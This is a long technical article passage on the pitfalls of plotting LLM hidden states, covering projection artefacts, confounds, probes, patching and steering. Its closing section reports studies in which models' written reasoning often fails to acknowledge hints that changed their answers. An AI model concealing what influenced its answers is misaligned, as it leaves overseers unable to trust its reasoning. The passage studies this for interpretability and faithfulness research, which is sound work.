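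The remedy is to vary the data as well as the seed. Nylund and colleagues added random noise at 1 or 5 per cent of the data's standard deviation before each run, which reduced the false structure without much effect on standard measures of plot quality. Larger amounts of noise damaged the fine detail. The other option is to leave out some of the points each time. With an agent's reasoning steps, it makes sense to leave out whole tasks, since removing single steps leaves very similar ones in place.

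Before comparing the plots, the software should rotate, flip and rescale each one to match the first as closely as possible. The builder can then take the median position of each dot, or draw an ellipse around its positions across the plots. A large ellipse shows that the dot moved a lot between plots, so its position means little.

*Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* includes UMAP plots that were repeated after a reviewer asked about stability. In every run, the outputs of the models' attention and feed-forward parts occupied separate regions. PCA also separated them, in vectors averaged over many texts. This is better evidence that the separation is real than any number of UMAP runs, because PCA cannot create such a gap.

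Other features of the plots were less stable. The GPT-2 plots hardly changed, but in a set of six LLaMa plots, stray points compressed the main cluster moderately in two plots and severely in another. The problem nearly always occurred in the larger fits, to 500,000 hidden states, and the researchers suggest that a few rare states cause it whenever the random sample includes one. About 40 such states among the 5.8 million would be consistent with this, because a sample of 100,000 would include at least one about half the time, and a sample of 500,000 about 97 per cent of the time. Nobody has identified these states, so the explanation remains a guess.

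The stray points also show how badly UMAP can misplace dots. The researchers went through 15 of their 64 texts for one plot and found stray points in two, with a single point in one text and 137 in the other. UMAP drew the single point almost on top of one of the 137, although their cosine similarity was only about 0.08, which means their directions were almost unrelated. Points within the group of 137 had similarities of around 0.9. A viewer would have seen one small cluster and assumed that all its points had a common cause.

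### Smooth arcs from random walks

PCA avoids most of these problems, but it produces its own artefact when the points form a path. Suppose each step vector in a run equals the previous one plus a random move of length 1. In thousands of dimensions, any two random moves are almost at right angles. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance between step s and step t is therefore approximately |t − s|, the number of moves between them. All such runs of the same length therefore have nearly the same shape, and PCA draws nearly the same curve for each.

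Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out that curve. The variance along component k is proportional to:

λₖ = 1 / (2 − 2cos(πk/n)) ≈ n² / (π²k²)

The sum of 1/k² over all k is π²/6, so these variances add up to about n²/6. Dividing one by the other gives the share of component k:

share of component k = 6 / (π²k²)

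The share of variance is 61 per cent for the first component, 15 per cent for the second and 7 per cent for the third. (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein give a total of n(n + 1)/2, which applies before centring, but reach the correct formula by requiring the shares to add up to 1.) A two-dimensional plot of pure drift therefore accounts for 76 per cent of the variance, which many people would take as a sign that the plot shows something important.

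The position of step t on component k is proportional to (1/k) · cos(πkt/n). With suitable scaling, the first two coordinates, x and y, lie on the parabola y = x² − ½. The run starts at (1, 0.5), passes through (0, −0.5) halfway, and ends at (−1, 0.5). A reader could easily describe this as an agent setting out, reaching a turning point and heading for its answer.

The derivation assumes that the run has many steps, that the moves average zero, and that they vary in many more directions than there are steps. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found an excellent match in a simulation with 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. With 1,000 dimensions, the curves were noisier but had the same shape. The number of steps hardly matters if the moves are equally long and at right angles. For a run of 10 such steps, the exact shares are 62 and 16 per cent. The condition on directions matters more for hidden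 states, because 40 dimensions can hold half of their variance. A run of several hundred steps may well violate this condition, in which case a simulation with realistic moves is a better guide than the formula.

If the moves have a constant drift, the first component captures the drift and the rest behave like a random walk. The text getting longer could cause such a drift, so a long, straight path doesn't necessarily mean the agent is making progress.

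Noise can also produce a path that seems to settle. Suppose that before each random step, the vector moves a fraction α of the way towards a fixed centre. In many dimensions, a run that starts at the centre moves outwards for roughly 1/(α(2 − α)) steps and then wanders at a nearly constant distance from it. If α is 0.1, the distance levels off after about five steps, and a reader could mistake this for the model having found its answer.

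An arc can appear whether a run drifted or made progress, so it is not evidence for either. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also plotted the training of ResNet-50, an image classifier. Its path through the middle of training strongly resembled a random walk, yet the network was learning and reached 71 per cent accuracy.

The 76 per cent applies to PCA fitted to a single run. If a builder fits PCA to 100 runs together, and each run drifts independently, their moves share no directions and the first two components hold only a few per cent of the variance. If the runs share an arc that accounts for a large share of the variance, that therefore rules out independent drift of this kind. A common effect of step number could still produce the arc, since every run gets longer.

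### Differences that look like right against wrong

A confound is a property that correlates with correctness in the data and could produce the pattern by itself. Its effect is present in the original vectors as well as in the plot, so a better projection won't remove it.

Suppose an agent attempts 500 easy tasks in one subject and 500 hard tasks in another. It solves 400 of the easy ones but only 100 of the hard ones. The easy tasks lie on the left of the plot and the hard ones on the right, so 80 per cent of the successful runs are on the left and 80 per cent of the failed runs are on the right. A classifier that uses only the side of the plot has an AUC of 0.80, but it does no better than chance within each subject because it has only learned which tasks are hard.

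| Confound | How it can separate right from wrong runs | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Step number | Wrong runs go on for longer, so their last dots come from later positions | Compare steps with the same number |
| Text length | Vectors that accumulate over the text change as it grows | Predict correctness from the token count alone |
| Topic | The model fails more often on some subjects | Compare right and wrong runs of the same task |
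| Formatting | Wrong runs contain more tables or error messages, or stop without a final answer line | Compare steps that end in the same token; remove the formatting and embed the text again |

The stray points in the LLaMa plots came from formatting and punctuation. Of the 137 in one text, 134 came from the vertical bar, a character that often separates table columns, and the other three came from a piece of a ruled line. The single stray point in the other text was a full stop. If an agent printed more tables in its failed runs, such points could look like a "failure cluster".

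### A checking procedure

The following checks should be done in order, because the first ones take little work and can make the later ones unnecessary. Before starting, the builder should set aside some tasks and not plot them. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) notes that researchers often use projections both to find patterns and to confirm them, which invites bias. The example is again the cluster of failed runs. There are 200 runs, each represented by one vector, and 60 of them failed.

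1. Vary the seed and the settings. Draw the plot with 20 seeds, with small and large neighbourhoods, with 1 and 5 per cent noise, and with a tenth of the tasks left out. If the cluster often breaks up or changes its members, drop the claim that the plot shows one. A real pattern may appear only at some settings, but then the evidence has to come from the original vectors.

2. Measure neighbour preservation for the dots in the cluster, because a good average over the whole plot can hide a bad corner. If their trustworthiness is near 0.5, or their recall is near chance, the plot has put strangers together and the cluster is not worth pursuing. Low continuity with high trustworthiness is less serious here. It means that the cluster may have further members elsewhere on the plot.

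3. Turn the claim into a number and compute it in the original space. For each failed run, find the ten nearest runs from other tasks and count how many of them also failed. Since 30 per cent of all runs failed, a result of about 30 per cent means that failed runs do not gather, and the user should drop the claim. Suppose the result is 45 per cent.

4. Compare the number with data that lack the pattern. Shuffle the labels "right" and "wrong" among the runs 999 times and recompute the number each time. (Sun and colleagues also used a shuffled-label control.) If the shuffled data reach 45 per cent b times, the p-value is (b + 1)/1,000. With b = 3 it is 0.004, but with b = 120 it is 0.12, and the user should drop the claim. When each run contributes many steps, the label has to move with the whole run, because 20 steps from one run are not 20 independent observations. Someone who tried 32 layers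 and kept the best must repeat that choice in every shuffle.

A claim about paths also needs a comparison with matched random walks. Each walk can be made from the run itself by reversing each move with probability one half and adding the moves up again. This keeps the length of every move but removes any consistent direction. If the real run is no straighter than most of these walks, its apparent progress is random drift. If the claim is about a turning point, shuffling the order of the moves gives a better comparison because it keeps the start and end in place.

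5. Match the runs on difficulty and length. Compare right and wrong runs of the same task with similar numbers of steps, or shuffle the labels only within such groups. If the difference shrinks to almost nothing, drop the claim that the plot shows correctness. The size of the difference matters more than the p-value here, since matching leaves fewer runs. Length needs some care, because a mistake can itself make a run longer, and matching then removes part of a real effect. All that the user can conclude in that case is that the plot adds nothing to a count of the steps.

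6. Test on the tasks set aside at the start. Keep the vectors, the layer, the axes and any threshold exactly as they were, and compute the number once. If it falls to chance, the pattern belonged to the original tasks. The user should also compare it with a simple predictor that knows only the length of each run. If the measure taken from the step vectors has an AUC of 0.72 on the new tasks and length alone has 0.71, there is no reason to prefer the plot.

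## What plots of hidden states have shown about reasoning steps

Plots of hidden states show fairly reliably how far a model has got with a problem. It is much harder to see whether the answer will be right, and any signs of this appear mostly near the end of the reasoning. Nearly all the evidence comes from small open models working on short mathematics problems.

### Step numbers separate clearly

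Sun and colleagues compared three versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1: the base model, the Instruct version, which Meta trained to follow instructions, and R1-Distill, which learned from reasoning written by a stronger model. The models solved school math problems from GSM8K. The researchers recorded the hidden state before each "Step" marker and before the marker that announces the final answer. In their t-SNE plots of the Instruct model, the dots for different steps overlap at early layers, but at deeper layers the dots for each step form their own region.

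t-SNE can exaggerate such regions, but the researchers also trained probes on the original 4,096 numbers. Each probe answers a yes-or-no question, such as "Is this step 3?". For step 2, accuracy passed 99 per cent by layer 2. For steps 3 to 5, it came close to perfect at deep layers in the base and Instruct models and stayed somewhat lower, but above 90 per cent, in R1-Distill. Probes trained on one version mostly scored above 90 per cent on the others at their best layer. On the harder problems of MATH-500, the lowest best-layer score was 85 per cent, for step 5.

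Always answering "no" to such questions would be right nearly 80 per cent of the time, because the Instruct model's solutions average 4.5 steps and contain at most one step 3. The near-perfect scores are well above that, so the separation exists in the original space. Step 1 is a special case because the token before the first "Step" is the end of the prompt, which has the same wording in every run. As expected, a probe identifies it at every layer.

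The model also has to write the number of the next step, so its hidden state may simply contain a count of the labels so far. Sun and colleagues tested this by applying the same probes to free-format answers. At the best layer, accuracy was 93 per cent for the first step and 83 to 88 per cent for the next four, compared with 59 per cent for probes trained on shuffled step labels.

That comparison overstates the result. The training procedure gives "yes" and "no" cases equal total weight, so a probe that finds no signal predicts "yes" far too often and scores well below 80 per cent. The free-format answers average just over five segments, so always predicting "no" would again score about 80 per cent if the test data keep the natural mix of steps. Averaged over all layers, accuracy for step 5 was only 71 per cent in answers that used "Step" unprompted and 75 per cent in the rest. An AUC for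 each step would show how much of the signal remains when the format changes.

*Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) trained a network to compress the middle-layer hidden states of a larger model, OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B (about 20 billion parameters), into a short sequence of codes. On new mathematics solutions, the codes formed stable paths that the researchers could read as phases of the work, although nobody had labelled any phases. Simpler ways of grouping the same states produced paths that switched back and forth between groups. The main evidence is a visual comparison of these paths, supported by a rough score from a language model, so it is weaker than the probe results.

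### Models that reason without writing

Duraipandian and colleagues studied COCONUT and CODI, two models that carry out six reasoning steps as vectors before they write anything, so headings and step labels cannot affect the plots. Both build on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. COCONUT feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, while CODI learns from a version of itself that writes out its reasoning. The researchers plotted all six steps for 8,792 GSM8K problems.

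The leading PCA directions show how far the reasoning has progressed. In COCONUT, the first two steps lie in a lower group, the last two in an upper group, and the middle two between them. CODI's steps split similarly from left to right. PCA cannot create such a gap, so early and late steps also differ in the original space.

The plots hardly distinguish correct runs from incorrect ones. In COCONUT, the average paths of the two groups overlap and follow nearly the same zigzag. The t-SNE plots of both models show only a weak difference. The hidden states could still encode correctness in a direction that the plots leave out, but the researchers did not train a probe to check.

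On the UMAP plot, each COCONUT step has its own region, while CODI's steps form two clusters, one with the middle steps and one with the first and last. The PHATE plot also separates COCONUT's steps, but CODI's are interleaved in two lobes. The researchers used neighbourhoods of only five points among more than 50,000, which tends to break data into pieces, so the PCA result is more reliable.

COCONUT's first and last steps lie close together on the PHATE plot, which Duraipandian and colleagues read as a possible shortcut between early and late reasoning. But PCA puts the same steps in opposite groups, so the closeness may come from PHATE. Measuring the distance between the first and last steps in the original space would show whether they are close there too.

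The cosine between successive moves, which can be measured without the plots, is mostly negative in CODI, so the path keeps doubling back. If the six vectors were independent random points around one centre, the path would also double back, with an average cosine of about −0.5, because each point ends one move and starts the next. Doubling back is therefore not evidence of organised reasoning unless the cosine differs clearly from −0.5.

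Duraipandian and colleagues also measured the total length of the path. They write in their discussion that CODI's right answers come from shorter paths, but in their appendix they report slightly longer paths for right answers in both models. The appendix describes the actual measurements, so it is safer to rely on.

### Right and wrong answers part late

Written reasoning does differ between right and wrong answers. The table gives the average distances that Sun and colleagues measured between successive hidden states in the last layer of the Instruct model.

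| Move | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 to step 2 | 170.1 | 169.8 |
| Second-last step to last step | 79.9 | 75.7 |
| Last step to answer marker | 115.0 | 101.6 |

The first move is almost the same length for both groups, but by the last move, wrong answers travel about 12 per cent less far than correct ones. These distances are measured between the original vectors, so the projection can't have caused the gap.

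An average gap may be of little use for judging a single run, so the researchers' classifiers are a better test. Their AUC was about 0.63 for early steps and 0.87 for late ones, but the late figure came from the best of three training runs, which averaged 0.85. The late features include the state just before the answer marker, and the last step has usually stated the result by then, so the classifier is mostly checking a result that has already been written out.

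Sun and colleagues conclude that correctness shows in "how it gets there" as well as in where the model ends up, but their averages give little support for this. The final state alone, compressed to 128 numbers, predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.859. Adding the last move, which a plot would show as the line leading to the final dot, gave an AUC of 0.853.

The number of steps does not explain the result. A classifier given only the step count had an AUC of 0.65, and the late features still gave an AUC of 0.847 after the researchers balanced right and wrong answers for length. The gap in distances also remained among solutions with exactly four steps. A classifier using signals from the model's next-token predictions, such as how evenly it spread its probabilities, had an AUC of 0.77.

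A more serious problem is that the paper does not control for question difficulty. The model answered each question once, always choosing the most likely token, so no question has both a right and a wrong answer. Difficulty may itself affect the path. According to *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning* (2026), a single number that describes how many directions a path spreads over is highly predictive of a problem's difficulty. The classifier may therefore be partly detecting hard questions.

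### Comparing attempts at the same question

Comparing several attempts at the same question controls for difficulty. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, sampled 32 answers to each question from four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They trained a linear probe to predict whether an answer would be correct from the hidden states about 15 per cent of the way through it. They tested the probe both on answers to different questions mixed together and on right and wrong answers to the same question.

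| Task | AUC across questions | AUC within a question |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Logical deduction | 0.72 | 0.52 |

These are averages over the four models. For the Llama model that Sun and colleagues also used, the AUC on GSM8K fell from 0.72 to 0.56. R1-Distill was an exception on that task, as its AUC fell only from 0.63 to 0.62. In general, though, the early signal was almost entirely about the question.

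A second test on GSM8K supports the same conclusion. He and colleagues cut answers off at various points, added "The answer is", and let the model finish 128 times. When they cut an answer off near the start, almost none of the forced answers were right, although a probe could already predict from the hidden states whether the full answer would be right. The early states therefore indicate whether the model is likely to solve the question, long before it has the solution.

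Later states contain more than information about a question's difficulty. He and colleagues also trained a probe on the tokens just before the answer and tested it within questions. For the same Llama model, the AUC was 0.71 on GSM8K and 0.83 on MATH-500. Sun and colleagues had obtained about 0.85 on GSM8K across questions. The two studies sample and prompt differently, so the gap between 0.85 and 0.71 only roughly indicates the effect of difficulty, but the within-question result suggests that part of the late signal does not come from difficulty. With Qwen3-4B on GSM8K, however, the probe before the answer scored 0.48, no better than chance.

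### Lining up runs by phase

Comparing runs by step number has another drawback, which is that the same number can refer to different kinds of work. Step 2 may set up the problem in one solution and contain the main calculation in another. He and colleagues therefore convert step numbers into phases according to how far through the solution they come:

phase = 1 + round( (j − 1)(K − 1) / (L − 1) )

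Here j is the step number, L is the number of steps in the solution, and K is the number of phases, set to the most common number of steps in the training data. With five phases, the steps of a three-step solution fall into phases 1, 3 and 5, and those of a seven-step solution into phases 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 and 5. Step 2 of the short solution is compared with step 4 of the long one because both are in phase 3.

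For each phase, the researchers pair right and wrong answers to the same question and train a linear scorer to rank the right one higher. The next table compares the last-phase scorer with three ordinary probes. Each figure is the average of the within-question AUCs they report for 12 combinations of model and task.

| Probe | Hidden states used | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed step number | Third step | 0.57 |
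| Relative position | Step nearest 80 per cent of the way through | 0.64 |
| Before the answer | Tokens just before the answer | 0.72 |
| Phase scorer | Last phase | 0.80 |

The scorer can also choose among answers. When it picked one of 32 answers to each GSM8K question, the Llama model's accuracy was 87.3 per cent, compared with 85.3 per cent for the best ordinary probe.

It is hard to tell how much of the gain comes from alignment. The last phase contains the last step of every solution, which can be found without a formula. The scorer also learned from many right and wrong pairs per question, while the ordinary probes learned from one answer per question. With the same training, using a relative position instead of a fixed step number raised the average from 0.57 to 0.64. This is a fairer estimate of the effect of alignment, although the relative position also falls later in long solutions.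 Training the paired scorer on fixed step numbers would separate the two effects.

The paper's plots have a similar weakness. With fixed step numbers, only the first step forms a clear cluster, and the normalised mutual information between clusters and steps (where 1 is a perfect match) averages 0.36. After alignment, it rises to 0.53. But the plot with fixed step numbers mixes questions, while the aligned plot shows each question separately, so some of the improvement may come from removing differences between questions.

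Colouring the dots by relative position is still a sensible precaution when runs differ in length. It can be done only after a run has finished, because relative position depends on the total number of steps. It also matches up similar steps only if solutions spend similar shares of their length on each kind of work. If a solution has a long set-up and a quick calculation, some of its set-up steps will have the same colour as calculation steps in other solutions.

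### What the written text already reveals

Even when answers to the same question are compared, hidden states may only reflect something that is plain from the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examined models that pass a text through the same layers several times. It paired a right and a wrong answer to the same question and looked at 48 tokens from before the result appeared in either. A probe on the hidden states picked the right answer in 71 per cent of 237 pairs, while a simple program that weighted the words in those tokens did so in 76 per cent. In 78 per cent of the pairs, the result came later in the right answer, so both methods may have been detecting which answer was about to finish.

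In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) found a similarly small advantage in long solutions by Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their correctness probe had an AUC of 0.81 with both models. A classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checked its work or backtracked, reached 0.78 and 0.77. The researchers had decided in advance to credit the hidden states with extra information only if the probe led by at least 0.05, which it did not.

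They also tried to find the step at which each failed solution went wrong. From many points in a failed solution, they let the model continue several times and counted how often it reached the right answer. In some solutions, the model almost never recovered after a particular step. Others were near misses, in which a new continuation could have succeeded from every point tested.

With the larger model, the correctness probe scored a lost solution higher than a near miss 76 per cent of the time. A second probe, which used the same hidden states but was trained partly on how often the continuations succeeded, did so only 40 per cent of the time. In a plot with a probe axis, lost solutions would therefore mostly lie above near misses if the axis used the first probe and below them if it used the second, and readers could not tell from the plot which order to trust.

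No single probe located the fatal step better than a rule that picked a late step based only on the solution's length. With the smaller model, a probe trained to find that step did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. An average of five such probes beat it, but only under one of two training settings. A sharp turn in a path is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning went wrong there.

### Paths through the layers of one step

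A path can also follow a single step through the layers of the model. In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) drew such paths for two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, doing medical reasoning. At each layer, they averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a step, then joined the averages in layer order. On the PCA plot, the paths of factually wrong steps fluctuate more than those of correct ones, especially in the middle and late layers.

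Step length could produce this effect, because an average over ten tokens varies more than an average over a hundred, so short steps may have more jagged paths whatever they contain. Zhao and colleagues sorted the steps into groups with similar numbers of tokens and line breaks and drew the plot again. The difference was still visible in every group. This is a reasonable control for length, but they judged the difference from the projection and give no numerical measure of it for the matched groups. The two counts also measure a step's complexity only roughly.

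Their detector, PULSE, works in the original space. It computes the angle and distance between the vectors from each pair of neighbouring layers, then divides them by the angle and distance between the vectors from the first and last layers used. With Qwen2.5, this gives 36 numbers for layers 7 to 25, which a small neural network turns into the probability of an error. The researchers trained the network on 4,348 steps that GPT had labelled and two graduate students had partly checked.

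| Method | Medical questions, Qwen | Medical questions, Llama | Biology, Qwen | Biology, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of next-token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Single score for movement between layers | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Probe on hidden states from all layers | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| PULSE | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.79 |

The figures are AUCs for detecting a wrong step. On medical questions, PULSE performs about as well as the probe on the full hidden states. It does better on biology, which was not in the training data. The second row comes closest to what a viewer sees on the plot, since it reduces the whole path to one number. It is weaker than PULSE throughout, so the trained network must use something more specific than how much a path swings.

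The signal also does not depend on hedging words. After Zhao and colleagues removed steps containing words such as "may" or "unclear", the AUC for Qwen on medical questions fell only from 0.746 to 0.744. But a detector with an AUC at this level still raises many false alarms. On the same questions, PULSE found 86 per cent of the wrong steps, but half of the steps it flagged were actually correct.

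Question difficulty could explain this result too, because the test pools steps from many questions and hard questions contribute more of the wrong steps. Most solutions contain several steps, so the researchers could compare wrong and correct steps within the same solution without collecting new data.

### Larger models and harder tasks

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* compared reasoning models with ordinary versions from the same families, using models with up to 32 billion parameters and problems that included programming and logic. It measured how direct each path was using the ratio that Zhou and colleagues call speed, but calculated it in the original space.

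For the reasoning models, harder programming problems came with less direct paths (median correlation between difficulty and directness, −0.73). This doesn't necessarily mean the models wandered, because harder problems also get longer solutions, and greater length by itself lowers directness. After the researchers removed the part of directness that length could predict, the correlation was +0.41 for the reasoning models and −0.04 for the ordinary models.

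The reversal also appeared in the other subjects, but the contrast between the two kinds of model was less consistent. In mathematics, the corrected figures were +0.05 for reasoning models and −0.11 for ordinary ones, and in logic problems they were +0.26 and +0.24. The size of the effect also depended on the formula used to correct for length. These results concern difficulty, and the researchers say their statistics do not directly measure the quality of reasoning. Still, someone who plots raw paths of unequal length could reach the opposite conclusion from someone who corrects for length.

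It is unclear how far these findings apply to agents. Sun and colleagues tested only one family of models, and their GSM8K solutions usually have three to five steps, whereas an agent run can contain hundreds of tool calls. Their step probes transferred well to other tasks, but their correctness predictor did not. Its AUC fell from 0.87 on GSM8K to 0.73 on MATH-500 and 0.64 on MMLU. The lowest AUC, 0.60, came when the same model answered GSM8K questions in free format. A predictor that loses most of its signal when only the layout changes would probably need retraining for each agent and each kind of task.

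## Testing whether the model uses what the plot shows

A plot or a probe can show that a hidden state contains some information, but not that the model uses it. To find that out, someone has to change the hidden state during a run and see whether the output changes.

### A probe that mistakes length for failure

Suppose a model answers 500 short questions and 500 long ones, and fails 100 of the short ones and 350 of the long ones. Early in the answer, a direction v in its hidden states encodes whether the question is long, and the hidden states contain no other information about whether the answer will be right. A probe trained to predict failure will learn v, because 78 per cent of the failures come from long questions and only 27 per cent of the successes do. The probe's AUC will be about 0.75. On a plot with v as an axis, most of the failed runs will fall on one side, and the person building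 the plot may well label that side "will fail".

Changing the questions shows that the label is wrong. If someone pads the 500 short questions with irrelevant sentences that do not confuse the model, the model still fails only 100 of them. But the probe now predicts failure for all 500, and its AUC on this set is 0.5. The failure probe has only what *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that control robots, calls "weak decodability", meaning that a probe works on data like its training data. With "strong decodability", a probe still works, without retraining, after someone has deliberately altered the inputs.

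Relabelling the axis "long question" would make the label accurate, but the model might not use question length either. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls such unused information "epiphenomenal".

### About to write an answer, or decided on it

A path may approach one of the possible answers because the hidden state reflects the word the model is about to write, not because the model has chosen that answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this explanation in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*. They gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and kept the runs that ended correctly. In 353 of these, the model mentioned a wrong candidate before it first named the right one. They took the hidden state just before the wrong candidate appeared and trained one probe to identify the candidate about to appear and another to identify the final answer.

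The first probe was right 97 per cent of the time, against 23 per cent for guessing, and the second 22 per cent, against 19 per cent. The gap was almost as large from layer 20 onwards as at the last layer. The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. The probe was at chance sixteen tokens before the answer's first mention in the conclusion, reached 86 per cent one token before it, and fell back to 39 per cent two tokens after it.

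A different experiment gave the opposite result. Han and colleagues probed Qwen3-8B as it reasoned at length about general-knowledge questions, and could read its final answer much more easily than the candidate it would mention next. The two experiments differed in model, task, positions and type of probe, so nobody knows which difference caused the reversal. Anyone who plots steps against possible answers should therefore also mark which answer the model mentions next. If the path just moves towards that answer, it shows very little about a decision.

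### Patching, ablation and steering

Researchers commonly change a hidden state h during a run in three ways. In the formulas below, v is a direction of length 1, h′ is the hidden state from another run at the same layer and a comparable position, and α sets the strength of the push.

| Test | New hidden state | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | h′, or h + (h′·v − h·v)v to transfer only one direction | Does the output change towards that of the other run? |
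| Ablation | h − (h·v)v | Does the model get worse at something without this direction? |
| Steering | h + αv | Does more of this direction push the output in the expected way? |

In the example above, one could patch the length coordinate from a long question into the model's run on a short one. If the failure rate stays at 20 per cent, the direction does not cause failures, however well it predicts them. Replacing the whole hidden state would be a poor test because it would also transfer the subject of the long question and the next word.

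Any disturbance can change an answer, especially if two answers were about equally likely. Each test therefore needs a control that changes the hidden state by the same amount in a random direction. In ablation, removing the state's component along a random direction usually changes the state too little. Suppose h has length 64 and 4,096 dimensions, and its component along v is 8. Its component along a random direction is typically about 64/√4096, or 1, so the control should subtract 8 along that direction instead.

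*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct uses the features that a probe relies on to separate true from false statements. The researchers broke the probe's direction down into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each hidden state as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe, and again by how strongly it affected the model's output. The two rankings shared only about 12 per cent of their features. Removing features on both lists reversed up to 27 per cent of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on reversed 6 per cent, and removing random ones reversed 1 per cent.

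These figures also show that a random direction is a weak control. The probe-only features reversed six times as many answers as random ones, so they would have passed that control, yet they had far less effect than the features the model relied on. A stricter control uses a direction the model probably relies on for something else, such as one from a probe for an unrelated property.

Correctness itself has proved hard to steer. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters on a number puzzle in which it combines six numbers to reach a target and writes "BACK" when it abandons an attempt. A program can check at every step whether the target is still reachable, so the researchers had exact labels for intermediate steps as well as the final answer. Probes predicted the final outcome better than chance early in a run,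 and their AUC rose to about 0.94 by the end. The researchers then tried to steer the model along directions taken from probes, directions taken from differences between averages, and vectors optimised directly to make correct answers more likely, but none consistently improved its reasoning.

This doesn't prove that the model ignores the information. The model could use a signal that the target is out of reach to decide when to backtrack. Pushing the state towards "on track" would then not supply the missing calculation, and might even stop the model from backtracking. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similarly mixed result on medical questions. Pushing along fixed directions did not correct the model's failures, but erasing the direction that predicted them lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points. Erasing a direction can hurt performance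 even when pushing along it doesn't help, because a model may need some information without benefiting from more of it. Several features can also share a direction, so a push meant for one disturbs the others.

### Steering a run back to the usual path

Sun and colleagues, whose probes could tell the steps of a solution apart, also tried to correct runs that strayed from the usual path. They took the final-layer hidden states before each "Step" marker in correct training solutions and reduced them to 128 principal components. The average for each step number, μⱼ, gave them an ideal path. During a new solution, the software computes two quantities at each step:

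δⱼ = ‖zⱼ − μⱼ‖

Dⱼ = the sum of the δ values so far

Here zⱼ is the current state in the same 128 dimensions. The first quantity detects a sudden departure and the second a gradual drift. If either exceeds a threshold, the software moves the state towards μⱼ along the 32 leading components, and it can do this several times in one solution. The researchers tuned the threshold separately for each step on held-out data.

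On six-step problems, accuracy rose from 75.4 to 83.0 per cent, consistent with a net gain of 13 questions out of 171. On seven-step problems, it rose from 67.7 to 75.4 per cent, consistent with a net gain of 5 out of 65. At least 97 per cent of the answers that had been right stayed right. With so few losses, the gain of 13 is unlikely to be luck, though the gain of 5 could be. Accuracy hardly changed on problems with five steps or fewer, which are the large majority.

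The experiment shows that changing hidden states in this way can improve answers. It does not show that straying from the path caused the errors, because the paper reports no control with random pushes of equal size. The model always chose the most likely token, so a small push in any direction could have changed how a failing solution continued, and some of the changed solutions would have succeeded. A good control would push at the same moments and by the same distance, but in random directions within the 32 components.

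The correction might also help for a reason that has little to do with the quality of the reasoning so far. The ideal path comes from the final layer, and if the correction also acts on that layer's output, it can affect only the next token, because no layer remains to carry the change to later positions. It might then work by changing whether the model starts a new step at that point, continues the current one or goes to the answer. Counting how often the correction changed the next token would help to show whether it does.

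The evidence on length is stronger. Sun and colleagues averaged the difference between the state before the answer marker and the states before the steps to get a direction from "still working" to "finished". As they expected, adding this direction shortened solutions and subtracting it lengthened them, and the effect grew fairly steadily with the strength of the change. For strengths up to 0.4, accuracy changed by only about 1 per cent. Above about 0.8, the model repeated the same content in loops, so the extra length no longer meant extra work. Random damage would be unlikely to produce opposite effects that both match the prediction, but a control using a random direction would help to show how much of the change is specific to this one.

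Neither experiment steered the model along the axes of a plot. The correction used 32 dimensions, and the distances that triggered it were measured in 128, so the results do not validate any pattern seen in a two-dimensional plot.

### What the written reasoning leaves out

Plots of text embeddings also cannot directly recover something that influenced the model's answer if the model left it out of the text.

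A common way to measure such omissions is to add a hint to a multiple-choice question, keep the cases in which the hint changes the model's answer, and count how often the reasoning acknowledges it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. When the hint was an answer suggested by the user, models acknowledged it in 53.9 per cent of cases.

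These rates depend on who or what classifies the cases. When Young applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For some kinds of hint, the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would by chance, so small differences in these rates between models mean little.

The choice of text to embed also matters. In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the models' reasoning but in only about 28.6 per cent of their final answers. A plot made from a closed model's visible replies would therefore miss many more acknowledgements than one made from full reasoning.

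Some researchers think that hint tests make written reasoning look worse than it is. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and points out that a model may mention a hint in a final check even if the hint didn't influence the earlier steps. This is a fair objection to treating these rates as a measure of honesty, but it matters less for a plot, because an influence the model doesn't mention will be missing from the plot whether or not the rest of the reasoning is faithful.

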